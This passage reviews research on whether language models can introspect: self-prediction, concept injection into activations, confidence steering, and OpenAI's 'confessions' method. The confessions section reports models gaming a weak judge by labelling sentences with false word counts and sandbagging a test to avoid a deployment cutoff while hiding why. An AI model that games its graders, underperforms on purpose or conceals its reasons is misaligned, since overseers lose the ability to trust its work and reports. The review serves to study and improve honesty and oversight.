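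The advantage disappeared on more useful questions. GPT-4o was at least as good as Llama at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user, which is close to what hint experiments measure. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by computing the short answer in its earlier layers and then reading off the requested property, which would work for one word but not for a whole story.

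Such a mechanism makes the result weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model that completes a sentence with "Fuji" may predict that any model would write "Fuji", and that prediction is right more often when the question is about itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a related objection, that a model's advantage in predicting itself may only reflect differences between the two models' training data or learning biases. Comparing a model with a near-copy of itself would be a stricter test, because the two would share most of their tendencies.

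In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using newer models, without training them in self-prediction. Their tasks include predicting a particular word of a response and recognising which of five wordings of a question produced a given response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from, so this advantage could arise if each model simply predicted that every model would answer as it would itself.

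Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, which they consider definitive evidence that it has access to its later behaviour. But a model could get the same result by hedging its predictions. For example, a model might choose the first option 70% of the time after reasoning, but 99% of the time when it answers immediately. The KL divergence (the researchers' measure of distance) from its reasoned choices would be 0.78 nats for its immediate answers, but only 0.08 for a forecast of 50%, which requires no self-knowledge.

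The corresponding test for confidence is whether a model is better than another model at predicting which questions the first model will answer correctly. According to Binder and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tried this in 2022, with mixed but generally positive results. The models it tested were of GPT-3's generation, so the test needs repeating with current ones.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

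Researchers can test access more directly by changing a model's activations but not the text, so that someone who reads only the text cannot detect the change. Anthropic published experiments of this kind in October 2025. *Signs of introspection in large language models* summarizes them, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the full account.

Lindsey first finds a direction in the model's activations for a concept. For the concept of text in capital letters, for example, he subtracts the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capitals. He then tells the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, adds the direction on some trials, and asks whether the model notices anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything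 from which it could have inferred the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. They were the best models tested, but they still usually failed, and newer models have since replaced them. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented other details in their reports, such as the claim that the thought felt unnatural.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked about it without mentioning introspection. The model called the word an accident. When they had also injected the direction for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model can't have been judging only from the text. The activations affected the report, but the report was misleading because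 the researchers had planted both the word and the apparent intention.

Singh and colleagues question what the first experiment detects. Every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would give the same reports. They added a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, without any injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B roughly reproduced the Claude results on the original task, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When the models could choose manipulation through the prompt as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation.

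These results show that a correct "yes" is weak evidence that a model can recognise an injection. They don't show that the models lack access to their states, because a prompt about an obsession also changes the activations, and a model might detect the resulting state without identifying its cause. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models from the original study, which may be better at distinguishing injections from prompts.

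A harder test is to ask a model where the change occurred. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one of them and asked the model which one. Hahami and colleagues had found that an injection can make a model more inclined to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, and this design avoids that problem. The finished base model, before any post-training, was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

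The information was also easy to find, since a linear probe on the activations located the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. Early in training, when the model answered at chance, the probe was already right 98.3% of the time. A probe reached 37.2% even in a network with random weights. The injection was four times the typical size of the activations and left a trace that later layers carried forward. A model that can report such a large trace may not be able to report subtler things about its processing.

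The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the layer, falling to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The result of one experiment therefore doesn't prove that a model can make such reports in general, or that it can't make them at all.

### What changes when internal confidence changes

These injections involve arbitrary concepts, but reliable self-knowledge depends on whether a model uses its own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tests this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. The models first answered every question, and the researchers derived a confidence score from the token probabilities. The researchers then asked the questions again with an added option to abstain.

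GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did, measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. In a joint statistical model, confidence had about ten times the effect of difficulty or of the question's wording and topic. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o abstains simply because a question looks hard.

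Its abstentions were still poorly chosen. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Assuming its answers didn't otherwise change, about 60% of the abstentions were on questions it had previously got right. The prompt encouraged caution with a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B.

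1. They selected 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it was less so. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups differed in confidence and not in accuracy.
2. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to obtain a direction for confidence.
3. They added or subtracted small multiples of this direction while the model answered 500 other questions.

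Without intervention, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest intervention towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The interventions did not add to the model's knowledge. The model answered about 14% of all questions wrongly at the low-confidence extreme and 43% at the high-confidence extreme, and only about half of the additional answers were right.

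The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the real answers and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in how the model acted at a given level of confidence. The first figure is less informative than it seems, because the model chose whichever option had the highest probability, so taking probability away from abstention almost directly means abstaining less. The direction also came from questions that differed partly in the probability of abstaining. The experiment clearly shows that an internal signal controls whether the model answers, but less clearly that this signal represents the chance of being right rather than a willingness to answer.

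The researchers also used a probe to look for hidden knowledge of correctness in Gemma's activations just before its answer. The probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the token probabilities. It also didn't improve predictions of abstention beyond what the model's two confidence measures provided. The researchers conclude that the model acts on internal confidence but has no privileged access to whether it is correct.

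Verbalised confidence is separately linked to abstention, which the researchers see as a possible sign of self-evaluation because the model rates its answer in a separate run after reading it. But another model could also read the same question and rate the answer. Comparing the two ratings would show whether the first model's rating adds anything that another model's couldn't.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

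Even if a model has information about its own conduct, training may favour hiding it. A model that cheats on a programming test loses its reward if it admits this in the answer. OpenAI's "confessions" method removes this penalty by asking the model for a separate report after it answers. The report lists the instructions the model should have followed, states whether it complied with each, and notes any doubts. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty, and the result doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Some methods similarly use separate rewards for answers and stated confidence.

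In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why honest reports should earn a model more reward even when the judge is imperfect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more on the task. In its report, however, the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to where it did so. If the judge accepts a true admission more than 50% of the time and a false denial only 50% of the time, admitting the cheating earns more than denying it. The argument therefore depends on misconduct being easy to demonstrate once someone knows where to look.

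In one experiment, a model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and a judge that was bad at counting scored its answers. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the model's confessions approached 100%, even though the same judge scored them.

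A later training run produced mixed results on tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, it more often admitted that this had broken a specific instruction, and less often said that it was unsure. But confessions got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The prompt included a rule that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. The model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't mention that it did so to stay below the limit.

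The appropriate measure of unreported misconduct is the share of misbehaving responses that the model doesn't admit to. Dividing by all responses instead can make a method look much better than it is. For example, a model that misbehaves in 5% of its responses and never confesses would have a rate of only 5%, even though it leaves 100% of its misconduct unreported.

Confessions are also less suited to ordinary errors. Barak and colleagues found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they knowingly broke a rule. A model that has learned the wrong capital of Australia breaks no rule by stating it and so has nothing to confess. Training models to confess therefore can't replace calibrated confidence.

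An honest confession does not demonstrate privileged access either. The model can reread its answer and chain of thought, but so could another model. It can also use the activations from when it wrote the answer, which might give it an advantage. Barak and colleagues proposed comparing confessions about a model's own responses with confessions about another model's, but had not yet done so. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the confession detected less than one that read the chain of thought, though most of these tests concerned the influence of hints rather than wrongdoing.

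### Observations that would separate the explanations

The "bread" experiment and the nine-sentence test are evidence that models do more than imitate the many descriptions people give of themselves in training text. If models were only imitating, changing their activations without changing the text they're given shouldn't produce accurate reports of the change. Imitation could still explain the details that no one can verify, such as how an injected thought felt.

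If models instead had a single, limited ability to inspect their own states, models that did well on one kind of report should also do well on others. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. In the experiments by Naphade and colleagues, models that did well on one task often did poorly on another. Training Binder's models to predict their own behavior did not consistently improve their performance on less closely related tests of self-knowledge. Lindsey found that the response to the inserted word depended on an earlier layer than two of the other abilities, which suggests separate mechanisms. These results fit better with access that varies by task, although tasks that are too easy or too noisy could also hide a common ability.

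An experiment could test whether a model's stated confidence draws on access to its own knowledge or only on how hard a question looks. A researcher would take two copies of one model and a list of equally obscure people, and teach each copy the birthdays of a different half of the list, without training either copy to state confidence. Each copy would then state its confidence about every birthday on the list. If the copies had access to their own knowledge, each would be more confident about the half it had learned and would predict its own success better than the other copy could, whereas copies that judged only by how hard the question looked would be no more confident about their own half.

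This design would need one more control. In a study described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models reported these weights accurately, but they may have been drawing on a description stored during training rather than observing their own decisions. To rule this out for confidence, the researcher could disturb the memory of particular birthdays in a copy of the model after training and check whether its confidence falls only for those people.

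Even a positive result would not show how the model does it. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could follow a simple rule, reporting an intervention whenever its activations exceed a certain size, without representing anything about its own state. They would not count this as introspection in the strong sense. Such a rule would still be enough for a user who needs to know when an answer is doubtful, if it responded reliably to missing knowledge.
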